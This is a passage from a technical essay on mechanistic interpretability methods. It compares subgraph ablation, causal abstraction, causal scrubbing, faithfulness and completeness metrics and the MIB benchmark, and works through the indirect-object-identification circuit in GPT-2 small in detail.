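A map from the network's h1 to the circuit's h1 would have to translate the same value, 1, as both 1 and 0. The same problem affects h2. The circuit gives the right output on every input, but it isn't a constructive abstraction of the network under any alignment that matches the hidden units one to one.

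The translation fails because the two readings leave components out in different ways. Ablation replaces a component's contribution with another value, whereas an alignment that ignores a component lets it keep running, so the high-level model has to account for any effect that component has on the other variables. The circuit can leave out c because c is ablated when the circuit is run, but the hidden units of the intact network still vary with c.

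This result is compatible with Geiger and colleagues' construction. Their abstraction is the model containing X, Y and Z, and the subgraph only determines which connections to cut. The claim "this subgraph preserves the behaviour" can therefore be expressed as an abstraction claim, but this doesn't imply that the subgraph is an abstraction.

Ignoring the distinction can make evidence for a subgraph look like evidence for an algorithm. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes circuit research as finding a circuit and interpreting it as a human-understandable algorithm. Yet it counts a subgraph as a faithful mechanistic explanation if the behaviour survives when everything outside the subgraph is ablated. The toy circuit passes this test whether we interpret its hidden units as "a and b", as "a or b", or not at all.

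The same paper warns that the usual workflow, which takes one dataset for a task and returns one circuit, assumes that the model has a single mechanism for that task. If the model uses two mechanisms for different prompts, a subgraph containing both could preserve the behaviour without revealing that there are two.

In their mathematical appendix, Barez and colleagues keep tests of necessity and sufficiency separate from causal abstraction. A component is necessary if the behaviour disappears when we remove it, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. They use causal abstraction to test whether a description such as "this head implements copying" predicts the effects of interventions.

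### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a method that combines elements of both readings. The method uses a proposed algorithm to select part of a network, then tests the proposal with ablations. A hypothesis consists of the network's computational graph, a smaller graph called the interpretation, and a correspondence that matches each node of the interpretation to a different node of the network. Every edge in the interpretation must have a counterpart in the network.

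The interpretation therefore picks out a subgraph of the same shape. Geiger and colleagues describe this as pulling the high-level graph back into the network. A network edge belongs to the circuit if the nodes it connects correspond to high-level variables connected in the same direction. Researchers can first rewrite the network's graph in an equivalent form, for example by splitting one component's output into several directions. In the toy network, this would let us make the average of h1 and h2 a separate node.

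Redwood Research illustrates the method with a network that receives three numbers. Suppose the hypothesis is that node A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, node B checks whether the second is, and node D returns true if either check succeeds. A third node, C, also feeds into D but supposedly doesn't matter. Treating D as the output, one round of scrubbing could go as follows:

1. Choose a reference input at random, say (5, 6, 7).
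2. Start at D and look at the nodes that feed into it.
3. For A, choose a random input that gives the same answer to "is the first number greater than 3?", such as (8, 0, 4).
4. For B, independently choose an input that gives the same answer to "is the second number greater than 3?", such as (1, 9, 2).
5. For C, choose any input at all.
6. Repeat the process further back. A should depend only on the first number, so give it the 8 from its chosen input but take the other two numbers from a random input. Treat B in the same way, keeping its 9.
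7. Compute A, B and C from these inputs, run D on the results, and score its output as the network's answer to (5, 6, 7).

Researchers repeat this many times and compare the scrubbed network's average performance with the original's. If the hypothesis is right, the replacements shouldn't matter.

An ordinary subgraph test intervenes only on edges outside the circuit. Scrubbing also replaces the values carried by edges inside the circuit, so it can detect some mistakes about what a node represents. Suppose we rewrite the toy network so that the average of h1 and h2 is a node, and wrongly claim that this node represents "a or b". The inputs (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0) agree on "a or b", so under the hypothesis we can swap the node's value between them. The swap changes the output from 1 to 0, which counts against the hypothesis.

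However, scrubbing uses the high-level model only to decide which inputs are interchangeable, and never intervenes on it. It therefore tests whether the network groups inputs as hypothesized, not how to translate an activation into a high-level value. Redwood Research acknowledges that this is a weaker claim.

For example, suppose the network computes "a and b" but the high-level model outputs "not both a and b". The model's answer is wrong on every input. But two inputs agree on "not both a and b" exactly when they agree on "a and b", so scrubbing allows the same replacements as it would for the correct model and gives a perfect score. An interchange intervention test would reject this model because it compares the network's output with the model's.

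Geiger and colleagues therefore represent scrubbing with the same X, Y and Z as subgraph analysis. Z now records whether the network has been scrubbed, and the score measures the network's performance when Z is 1. The algorithm affects which replacements researchers make, but its variables don't appear in the three-variable model.

Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that decides whether parentheses are balanced. Broad claims about three attention heads, combined with detailed claims about two of them, recovered 88% of the performance, where 100% is the original performance and 0% is the performance with shuffled labels. Adding detailed claims about the third head lowered this to 72%. More specific hypotheses are harder to satisfy because they allow more replacements.

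A simple hypothesis about induction in a two-layer language model recovered only 35% of the performance. Redwood Research raised this to 86% by adding pathways to the hypothesis and letting the induction heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one.

One of the method's developers has since described its core contribution as negative results about interpretability, which led the team to abandon such work a few months later. The developer thought others hadn't built on the method partly because it made their explanations look bad. Another researcher replied that explanations of modular arithmetic in toy models had held up quite well when tested with the method.

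### What the tests accept

Erik Jenner and colleagues compared causal scrubbing with interchange interventions and found that each accepts some explanations that the other rejects. Their simplest example is an explanation that copies the network's graph and makes every node store the values of all its parents. This explanation just passes the input along without computing anything, but causal scrubbing always accepts it. Because the explanation treats all the information at every node as important, none of the replacements it allows can change the result.

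A commenter who had used causal scrubbing replied that the restriction to such replacements wasn't fundamental, and that nobody had yet written up an extension. A perfect score means little if the hypothesis permits hardly any replacements. Redwood Research recommends starting with broad hypotheses and making them more specific, which gives some protection against this.

The usual interchange intervention test, like causal scrubbing, compares only final outputs, so an explanation can pass even if it includes mechanisms that the network lacks. Jenner and colleagues call these mechanisms "hallucinated circuits".

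We can construct an example with the toy network. We start with the correct high-level model, in which V means "a and b" and determines the output, and add a variable U that means "a or b" but has no effect on anything. We align V with (h1 + h2)/2 and U with (h1 − h2)/2. The second direction contains c, and the network's output doesn't depend on that direction. Patching U therefore changes neither the network's output nor the high-level model's, and patching V changes both in the same way. The interchange intervention accuracy is 100%, although the network has no representation of "a or b".

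Full causal abstraction would reject this explanation because it also compares the intermediate variables. On (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0), c is 0, but U should be false on the first input and true on the second, so no translation of c can match U on both. Jenner and colleagues note that a score of 100% implies a valid abstraction if the high-level model has only one intermediate variable, but not if it has several. They suggest that preferring simpler explanations might exclude some invented mechanisms, but they don't know whether it would exclude them all.

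Another option is to check each step separately. Jenner proposed "locally consistent abstractions", which use explicit maps and require each high-level variable to follow correctly from its immediate parents. Méloux and colleagues' consistency condition has the same local form. Such a check would reject U, but it can miss duplicated mechanisms. If c is always 0 in the toy network, h1 and h2 are two copies of "a and b", and a local check may accept an explanation that mentions only h1. An interchange intervention would expose the omission, because patching h1 from (0, 1, 0) into (1, 1, 0) changes the output to 0.5, while the explanation predicts 0.

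Causal scrubbing is stricter than the other methods in that it treats every path from input to output as if it had its own copy of the network's components, so it can mix values from more inputs than an ordinary interchange intervention can. This may expose errors that the other tests miss, but the computation can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation. Causal scrubbing is also more lenient in that it compares average results, so errors can cancel if the scrubbed output is too high on some inputs and too low on others.

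Jenner doubts that researchers should always use the strictest test. Full causal abstraction rules out invented mechanisms and requires an explanation to include every mechanism that matters to the output, but it is unclear what "matters" means when the aim is to explain only ordinary inputs. In the earlier example, the two copies of "a and b" always agree unless someone intervenes. A researcher who plans to edit the network needs to know about both copies, but one may be enough for someone who only wants to predict the network's answers.

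## Faithfulness scores that assume the circuit lies inside the network

Researchers often sum up the evidence for a circuit in one number, called its faithfulness. The usual formula is

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)).

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) uses this version, and Mueller and colleagues adopted it for their benchmark. The terms are:

- m is a measure of the behaviour, averaged over many prompts. For IOI it is normally the logit difference.
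- N is the full network, and m(N) is its score with nothing ablated.
- C is the circuit, and m(C) is the network's score when we ablate everything outside C.
- ∅ is the empty circuit, and m(∅) is the score when we ablate everything. It shows how much of the behaviour would remain without any circuit.

If f is 0, the circuit does no better than the empty one, and if f is 1, it has the same average score as the full network. The value can also fall outside this range. For example, f is above 1 when a circuit has a larger logit difference than the network, which can happen if it omits the heads that make the right name less likely.

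### Why a high-level model has no such score

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) points out that a subgraph alone is not a runnable model. The ablation rule supplies the missing inputs, and the network supplies the weights of all the components. So m(C) is the score of N under a large intervention, and we can calculate it only if C is part of N.

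The procedure that discards the repeated name is not a part of GPT-2 small, so there is nothing "outside" it to ablate. It runs by itself and outputs a name, not logits. We could give it artificial logits and use its score as m(C), but f would then only compare the behaviour of two separate programs, and any program with the right answers would score well, whatever steps it used.

We could also find the activations that supposedly represent the repeated name and ablate everything else. This gives a valid f for those activations, but not for the procedure. As with the toy circuit, a wrong interpretation of the same activations would get the same f.

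This is easy to miss because Arad and colleagues use "faithfulness" for both the formula above and interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), so a claim of high faithfulness could refer to either.

### Changing only the ablation

Because m(C) and m(∅) both depend on the replacement values, f can change while the circuit, the network and the prompts stay the same. Suppose m(N) is 4, and we test one circuit with two kinds of ablation:

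| Ablation | m(C) | m(∅) | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.6 | 0 | (3.6 − 0)/(4 − 0) = 0.9 |
| Second | 3 | 2 | (3 − 2)/(4 − 2) = 0.5 |

With the second ablation, the replacement values still carry some information about the right answer, so the network scores 2 without any circuit. The faithfulness score counts only what the circuit adds to that 2.

The formula becomes unstable when the ablation barely lowers the logit difference. If m(∅) is 3.9 and m(C) is 3.8, then f is −0.1/0.1 = −1, even though the circuit keeps 95% of the network's logit difference. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, reports the score as invalid if the denominator is close to zero or has the wrong sign.

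Real circuits show similar shifts. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested several IOI circuits with different ablations. With mean ablation, a circuit from EAP-IG scored 0.99 and circuits from Edge Pruning averaged 1.49. With resample ablation, the scores were 0.91 and 1.00, so which method comes closer to the full network depends on the ablation. The handmade circuit scored 0.96 with mean ablation and 0.64 with resample ablation.

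This sensitivity has been known since at least 2024, when Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, listed six choices that go into an ablation experiment:

- how finely to divide the network, for example into heads or neurons
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- which replacement value to use
- whether to ablate at every token position or only at some
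- whether to corrupt a clean run or restore a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

Miller and colleagues compared seven published studies and found that no two had made the same six choices. They then varied some of these choices for the IOI circuit. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially, while ignoring the circuit's token positions lowered it. Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. They were most concerned about the version that ablated edges and used the circuit's token positions. It best represents the original hypothesis, but its median score was well over 100%.

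The score also depends on whether we average across prompts before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose the network's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 on the first and 2 on the second. Both average 2.5, so the circuit recovers 100%. If we calculate a percentage for each prompt first, we get 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found that the second method gave substantially higher scores for the IOI circuit. Scores for individual prompts also varied widely, and a few outliers were in the tens of thousands of per cent. A circuit can therefore match the network on average and still be far off on many prompts.

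Miller and colleagues argue against treating one ablation as right and the others as mistakes, using the small compiled transformers on which ACDC had done poorly with corrupted inputs. One of these networks calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". An edge from its input to an attention head carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. The edge is therefore necessary under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but irrelevant under resample ablation, which replaces it with an identical copy.

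The reference circuit included the edges needed under zero ablation, while the search methods used resample ablation. When Miller and colleagues used a reference circuit that matched the search methods' ablation, all three methods they tested recovered it perfectly. They conclude that the best circuit depends on the ablation and the metric as well as the prompts. For example, a researcher who wants the IOI circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name at all should use zero ablation, and one who takes that for granted should use mean ablation.

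### Faithful on average, but with different errors

A high f doesn't show that the circuit makes the same mistakes as the network. Zhang and colleagues compared their four kinds of IOI circuit with GPT-2 small, using mean ablation. The circuits agreed with the network on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it answers correctly, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it gets wrong, where the circuits mostly gave the right name.

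IOI errors are rare, so a search has few to learn from, but this doesn't fully explain the gap. On a set of difficult science questions, Gemma-2 answered 38.4% of the discovery examples incorrectly. A circuit with 1% of the model's edges reproduced 80.3% of the model's correct choices but only 54.4% of its wrong ones. Part of the difference may come from choices made by a narrow margin, which a small disturbance can flip. When Zhang and colleagues compared only prompts with similar margins, several of the gaps on science questions shrank, but all the IOI gaps remained.

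### Completeness and minimality

If a network has two redundant routes to the right answer, a circuit with only one of them can have an f of 1. Wang and colleagues introduced completeness to detect such omissions. A circuit C is complete if

|m(C∖K) − m(N∖K)| is small for every subset K of C,

where C∖K is the circuit without the components in K, and N∖K is the network without them. The circuit should respond to damage in the same way as the network does.

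Suppose the two routes are C₁ and C₂, and either one alone gives a score of 4. We propose C₁ as the circuit and let K be all of C₁. Removing K leaves the circuit empty, with a score of 0, but the network still has C₂ and scores 4. The difference of 4 shows that the proposed circuit omits C₂.

A full check is rarely possible, because even a circuit with 26 nodes has about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues sampled some at random, removed whole groups of similar heads, and searched for the subsets with the largest gaps. Later researchers often used a simpler test that removes the entire circuit at once. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) uses this test because a small sample of subsets can be unreliable.

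The simpler test goes by several names. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) calls it completeness and gives a perfect circuit 0, because removing it leaves none of the behaviour. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) calls its version "kill" and gives a perfect circuit 1, because removing it does as much damage as patching every component under study. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) treats necessity and completeness as the same property. In the example, the network would still score 4 without C₁, so C₁ would fail all of these tests.

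Minimality concerns unnecessary components. In Wang and colleagues' definition, every node v in C must have some set K of other nodes in C for which

|m(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − m(C∖K)| is large.

This allows for redundancy. Suppose a circuit contains both C₁ and C₂, and each route needs all its nodes. Removing one node from C₁ doesn't change the behaviour, because C₂ still works. But if we remove C₂ first, removing that node destroys the behaviour. The combined circuit is therefore minimal, even though C₁ alone is smaller and just as faithful. Other researchers define minimality differently. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, for example, measures it as the fraction of the network's edges in the circuit.

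Like f, these definitions require C to lie inside N. We can remove the same K from both only if its members belong to both, and we can ask what remains of N after removing C only if N contains C. We can delete a variable such as "the repeated name" from a high-level model, but without an alignment we don't know what to delete from the network.

### Six published circuits

In 2024 Shi and colleagues turned similar requirements into statistical tests and applied them to six circuits. Two belonged to transformers compiled from known programs. Researchers had found the other four in trained transformers. The IOI and greater-than circuits are in GPT-2 small, and the induction and docstring circuits are in much smaller models. The docstring circuit predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation.

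The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the network outperform each other about equally often. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining network's performance is still statistically related to the original's. To test minimality, Shi and colleagues added random, presumably useless paths to the circuit and checked whether removing each original edge mattered more than removing an edge from those paths.

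| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

These tests are strict. If a circuit scores 3.9 on every prompt and the network scores 4, the circuit fails the equivalence test because the network always scores higher, even though the circuit's f would be 0.975 with an m(∅) of 0. But a circuit that scores far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest could pass.

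The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the network's edges. But Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges, and about half of the greater-than circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness.

When Shi and colleagues used corrupted prompts for the ablation in their removal tests, removing the IOI or greater-than circuit did more damage than removing the whole network. If every edge carries its corrupted value, the network gives its usual answer to the corrupted prompt, whereas a partial removal mixes activations from two prompts. They concluded that the effect of removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

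### What trivial answers score

IIA does not require the circuit to lie inside the network, because the high-level model stays separate and the rest of the network runs normally. But it has other weaknesses, which appear when we score two answers that explain nothing.

If we call the whole network the circuit, m(C) equals m(N), so f is 1. C∖K and N∖K are also identical for every K, so completeness is perfect. Only minimality, or a limit on size, counts against this trivial answer. IIA is also 100% if we use the network as its own high-level model and align each activation with itself, because every intervention then matches.

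The other is an input-output model with no intermediate variables, such as "output the name that appears once". f, completeness and minimality are undefined for it, because no part of it lies inside the network. IIA can only be computed by swapping the entire input, so it equals how often the network gives the right answer. On IOI, GPT-2 small would get about 99% if we compare only the two names. A high-level model can therefore get a high IIA without making any claim about what happens inside the network.

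The two numbers also aren't on the same scale, because the formula for f subtracts the score of the empty circuit and IIA doesn't subtract any baseline. In the test for the carry in addition, a patch that did nothing would have had an IIA of about 25%.

A perfect IIA also doesn't imply that the aligned components form a self-contained part of the network. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) trained small transformers to match known algorithms under interchange interventions. The transformers reached 100% IIA, but nodes with no counterpart in the algorithm still affected the output.

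A network with three hidden nodes shows how this can happen. The nodes are A = x, B = x and D = −x, and the output is 3A + 2 + B + D. The high-level model has one variable, V = x, and outputs 3V + 2. We align V with A. Replacing A with its value from another input always has the predicted effect, because B and D cancel. With x = 1 and a source value of 2, the network and the high-level model both output 8. But if we replace B alone with 2, the network's output changes from 5 to 6, although B is supposed to play no part.

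Gupta and colleagues added a second training penalty for any change in the output when they intervened on a node outside the algorithm. In the resulting networks, the aligned nodes mattered and the others had little effect. The match still depends on the type of ablation, because some outside nodes had effects under zero ablation.

### A benchmark with separate scores

Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, MIB, doesn't try to put subgraphs and high-level variables on one scale. Its circuit track uses f, but they observe that researchers had been using faithfulness for two different purposes. Some wanted components that help the network perform a task, and others wanted every component that affects performance, including harmful ones. MIB therefore has two scores. If C_k is the circuit that a method returns when allowed a fraction k of the network's edges, then

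CPR is the area under f(C_k) from k = 0 to k = 1, and CMD is the area under |1 − f(C_k)| over the same range.

CPR is the integrated circuit performance ratio, and higher is better. CMD is the integrated circuit-model distance, and 0 is best. If one method's circuits have an f of 1.5 for the smaller half of the sizes and 1 for the rest, its CPR is 1.25 and its CMD is 0.25. A second method with an f of 1 at every size has a lower CPR of 1 but a perfect CMD of 0. The first method is better at finding components that promote the right answer, and the second is better at matching the network.

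Mueller and colleagues estimate these areas from ten circuit sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the edges. Averaging over sizes avoids choosing a cut-off, but it gives small circuits little weight. Researchers usually want circuits with at most 10% of the edges, but these account for only a tenth of the range. *Slaying the Hydra* proposes a score that gives them more weight.

The choice between CPR and CMD affects which method wins. In the 2025 competition on this benchmark, a combination of several discovery methods got the best CPR scores, while the team that dropped edges with inconsistent effects did best on CMD. Arad and colleagues found no clear overall winner.

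Methods also score better when they use the same ablation as the evaluation. MIB's evaluation uses corrupted prompts. On IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP had a CMD of 0.03 when it also used corrupted prompts to find the circuit, and 0.29 when it used averages.

The track for high-level variables normally uses IIA as its score. For IOI it uses a squared error, because the high-level model predicts a logit difference instead of an answer. A low CMD doesn't imply a high IIA, or vice versa. The tracks also use different examples. In the variable track, Mueller and colleagues discard every prompt that the network answers incorrectly, while CMD is meant to cover undesirable behaviour too.

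The two readings can still be used together. Mueller and colleagues looked for the IOI variables only in attention heads that Wang and colleagues had already identified as part of the subgraph, then used the variable track to test what the activations there represented.

### A network with a planted circuit

Since nobody knows the true circuit of an ordinary language model, f and CMD can only measure how well a subgraph preserves behaviour. To check whether a method finds the right edges, Mueller and colleagues used Gupta and colleagues' approach to train a small transformer that implements a simplified IOI circuit. The transformer has six layers with four heads each, and they knew which of its edges belonged to the circuit because they had trained it to implement that circuit.

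They scored each method with AUROC, the probability that a random edge from the planted circuit ranks above a random edge from outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1, and an uninformative one should average 0.5. The table also gives the CMD on IOI for two ordinary language models. One version of EAP-IG blends the prompts' token vectors ("inputs"), and the other blends the activations inside the network.

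| Method | Planted circuit, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small, CMD (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5, CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Exact edge patching measures each edge's effect directly, while the other methods estimate it. Exact patching has the best CMD on GPT-2 small, but ranks the planted edges worse than random scores do.

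These results don't establish that a circuit can be faithful without containing the right edges, though that may well be true. The first two columns come from different networks as well as different scores, and a direct test would need both scores for the same network. Exact patching could work well on GPT-2 small and badly on the planted model. Its poor CMD on Qwen-2.5 supports this explanation, because the task and score were the same as for GPT-2 small. The differences on GPT-2 small are also tiny, so they are weak evidence that exact patching is better even there.

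Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons for its failures. It was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and it tests edges one at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing many together. Neither reason explains the score of 0.28 well. Fewer examples should add noise and push the score towards 0.5, not far below it. EAP also scores edges separately, yet it reached 0.73.

In Gupta and colleagues' own experiments on 16 small transformers trained to implement known programs, ACDC, which uses exact interventions, performed best, though its lead over EAP-IG was not statistically significant. Plain EAP did badly. However, ACDC tests each edge after earlier removals, which differs from patching every edge in the intact network. The networks were different too, and many had very small gradients, which may have put EAP at a disadvantage. The planted-circuit column therefore gives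 good reason to doubt that exact measurements guarantee the right circuit, but it isn't a general ranking of methods. Gupta and colleagues also warn that their results may not carry over to larger models, because theirs are tiny and do only one task each.

### When containment is the right requirement

An engineer who wants to shrink a network or repair a fault could object that a score should require the circuit to lie inside the network. The engineer needs to know which components to keep or alter, and a high-level model can't be pruned. A subgraph with a high f can be useful to them even if nobody knows what algorithm it implements.

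This seems right, but it limits which ablations are suitable. A pruned network in ordinary use has no corrupted prompt to supply the missing values, so it has to run with zeros or with averages stored in advance. An f based on corrupted prompts could therefore greatly overstate how well the network will work. The engineer should test it with the replacement values it will have in use, and on every task it still needs to do.

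Editing requires different evidence. Disabling one of two redundant routes won't remove a behaviour, so someone who wants to remove it needs to check what the network can still do without the circuit. Someone who wants to change one piece of information and leave the rest alone, for example to make the model treat a different name as the repeated one, also needs to know how the network represents that information. An interchange intervention tests this directly, while f does not.

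## What the IOI circuit claims under each reading

Wang and colleagues published a list of attention heads for IOI and a procedure that the heads supposedly carry out, so they made claims under both readings. But the scores most often quoted from their work concern only the heads.

### The task and the 26 heads

Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, filling them with names from a list of 100 English first names and places and objects from a list of 20 common words. Each template comes in two orders, so the repeated name can appear first or second. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the repeated name, John, appears second. Every name, place and object is a single token, which keeps positions aligned when researchers average activations or swap them between sentences.

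The circuit contains 26 heads in seven classes. The table shows where each class is active in the example sentence and what it appears to do there.

| Class | Heads | Active at | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | attend to the first "John" and record its position |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | record that the word before was "John" |
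| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | find "went" from that record, and so locate the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | attend to the second "John" and steer later heads away from John |
| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | attend to names and lower their scores |
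| Backup name-mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | mostly take over if the name movers stop working |

The IOI circuit includes 18% of the model's heads but only 1.1% of the pairs of head and token position, because a head belongs to the circuit only at the position where it is active.

The model thus has two routes for detecting that "John" has occurred before, one through the duplicate-token heads and one through the previous-token and induction heads. The S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject", here John) collect the result and pass it to the queries of the name movers, which then attend more to "Mary" than to "John".

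Wang and colleagues supported these roles with separate experiments. The name movers gave the right name an average attention probability of 0.59, and the more they attended to a name, the more they raised its score. To test whether these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues multiplied the activations at a name's position by each head's output weights, as if the head attended only there. The name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

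Wang and colleagues tested the early heads on repeated sequences of random tokens. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads in the model, and 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three for attending to an earlier copy of the current token. Induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for the induction pattern. The evidence is weaker for 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, which they call "fuzzy". For example, 0.10 didn't show the duplicate-token pattern on random tokens.

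They summarise the algorithm in three steps:

1. Identify all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the remaining name (Mary).

They match these steps to the duplicate-token, S-inhibition and name-mover heads. The match is loose for the first step, because the duplicate-token heads detect a repetition and don't list the names.

### What the subgraph claims

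Under the first reading, the main claim is that the 26 heads are enough. When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every other head, the mean logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of it. (Their appendix lists 2.62 for what appears to be the same intact circuit, which would be 74%.)

The averages still supply the grammar and the fact that a name should come next, and the MLP blocks run as usual. Removing any single MLP block after the first had little effect, but removing all the blocks after the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so the model preferred "John". The 26 heads are therefore enough only with MLP blocks whose role nobody had examined in detail.

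A further claim is that the circuit includes everything the model uses for the task. In Wang and colleagues' completeness test, the circuit and the full network behaved similarly after random sets of heads, or a whole class of heads, were removed from both. But a search for the worst sets, adding one head at a time, found some that left the two up to 3.09 apart in logit difference, almost as much as the network's entire logit difference. One set it found combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head, and such mixtures make it hard to say what the circuit is missing.

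Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backup, negative and fuzzy heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the network's, closer than the full 26-head circuit's, so the case for the other 13 heads depends on completeness. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads easily exposed gaps in the smaller circuit, but the search for the worst sets found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

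The minimality test covers the last claim, that every head matters. Head 0.1 had the largest effect. With the other duplicate-token heads already removed, removing it lowered the logit difference from 1.90 to 0.60. Backup heads 9.0 and 11.9 had the smallest effect. With the name movers and negative heads already removed, removing either one lowered the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41, a change of about 1% of the network's score.

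This test measures the size of the change in logit difference but not its direction, so a head can pass without raising the logit difference. Head 9.6 passes because removing it, with the other two name movers gone, raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what determines where the S-inhibition heads attend, or what the MLP blocks and layer normalisation contribute. They skipped some checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads for lack of time. They also didn't work out how the induction heads signal a position instead of predicting the next word.

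None of these scores tests the procedure, since relabelling the heads would leave them all unchanged.

### The procedure as a causal model

Under the second reading, the three steps add one variable to the earlier causal model of IOI, which had R for the repeated name and O for the output. The new variable, L, is the list of names from which the model determines R and O, here (Mary, John, John). The roles that Wang and colleagues give to the heads suggest an alignment, and each variable has a natural interchange intervention:

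| Variable | Where it should be | Intervention | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | activations at the names, where the name movers read them | replace "Mary" with "Alice" in L | Alice |
| R | duplicate-token and induction heads, then S-inhibition heads | take R from a sentence that repeats Mary | John |
| O | name movers at the final position | take O from a sentence whose answer is Alice | Alice |

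Wang and colleagues ran swaps of this kind only for R. For L they relied on the test of the name movers' output weights. That test shows that these heads can copy a name, but it doesn't change a name during a run. They also didn't swap the name movers' outputs between sentences to test O, or set two variables at once using values from different sentences. Later researchers tested something close to O, as described below.

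### Avoiding a name or avoiding a place

The swaps for R revealed a problem with the procedure as stated. The model could represent the repeated name by its identity ("John") or by where it first appears (as the second name). On ordinary sentences, removing John and removing the second name both leave Mary. To tell these apart, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all four S-inhibition heads with the same heads' outputs on other sentences.

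The table applies their six conditions to the example. The base sentence always has its names in the order Mary, John, John, and the first column shows the order of names in the source sentence. The next two columns give the answers predicted by a procedure that stores R as a name and by one that stores R as a place. The last column gives the measured logit for the base sentence's right answer minus the logit for its repeated name, averaged over many sentences. In the example, a positive number corresponds to "Mary" and a negative one to "John".

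| Names in the source | R as a name | R as a place | Measured logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, John, John | Mary | Mary | 3.55 |
| Alice, Bob, Bob | undecided | Mary | 2.45 |
| John, Mary, Mary | John | Mary | 1.77 |
| John, Mary, John | Mary | John | −0.99 |
| Bob, Alice, Bob | undecided | John | −1.96 |
| Mary, John, Mary | John | John | −3.16 |

The version that stores a place predicts the preferred name in all six rows. The version that stores a name gets two rows wrong and gives no single answer in two others, because removing Bob from the list leaves both Mary and John. So if the S-inhibition heads carry R, "remove the duplicated name" is a poor description of what GPT-2 small does, and "avoid the place where the repeated name first appeared" is a better one.

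It is still incomplete, because the identity of the name affects the size of the logit difference. Wang and colleagues call the two influences the position signal and the token signal. They found that

logit difference ≈ 2.31 · position + 0.99 · token,

where "position" is 1 if the source has the repeated name in the same place as the base and −1 if it has it in the other place. "Token" is 1 if the source repeats the same name, −1 if it repeats the other one, and 0 if it repeats an unrelated name. For the fourth row, the formula gives −2.31 + 0.99 = −1.32, compared with a measured −0.99. The average error was 7% of the original logit difference.

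Wang and colleagues also traced the position signal to earlier heads. Changing this signal in the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as changing it in the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect. The token signal may come from the second "John" itself, since the S-inhibition heads attend to it directly.

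The position seems to be relative. When the patch came from sentences with a longer opening but the same distance between the two occurrences of the repeated name, the logit difference barely changed (3.57 instead of 3.56). This would fit a pointer such as "the same name, ten tokens back", though Wang and colleagues say they don't have a complete account of either signal.

They also checked one intermediate step. When both signals came from a sentence like the one in the last row, the name movers attended to the first "John" and copied it, as the account predicts. But the results in the table are averages over many sentences, and an average below zero doesn't show how often the answer changed.

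### Searching for the position variable

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) later measured that share in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Their high-level model stores R as a position. It determines whether the repeated name came first, then fetches the other name. They used DAS to search the activations for a single direction that represents this variable.

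IIA was highest, at about 70%, in the residual stream at the final position after layer 8. This location also fits the subgraph because, as *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) points out, the S-inhibition heads have finished writing by then and the name movers have not yet read the result.

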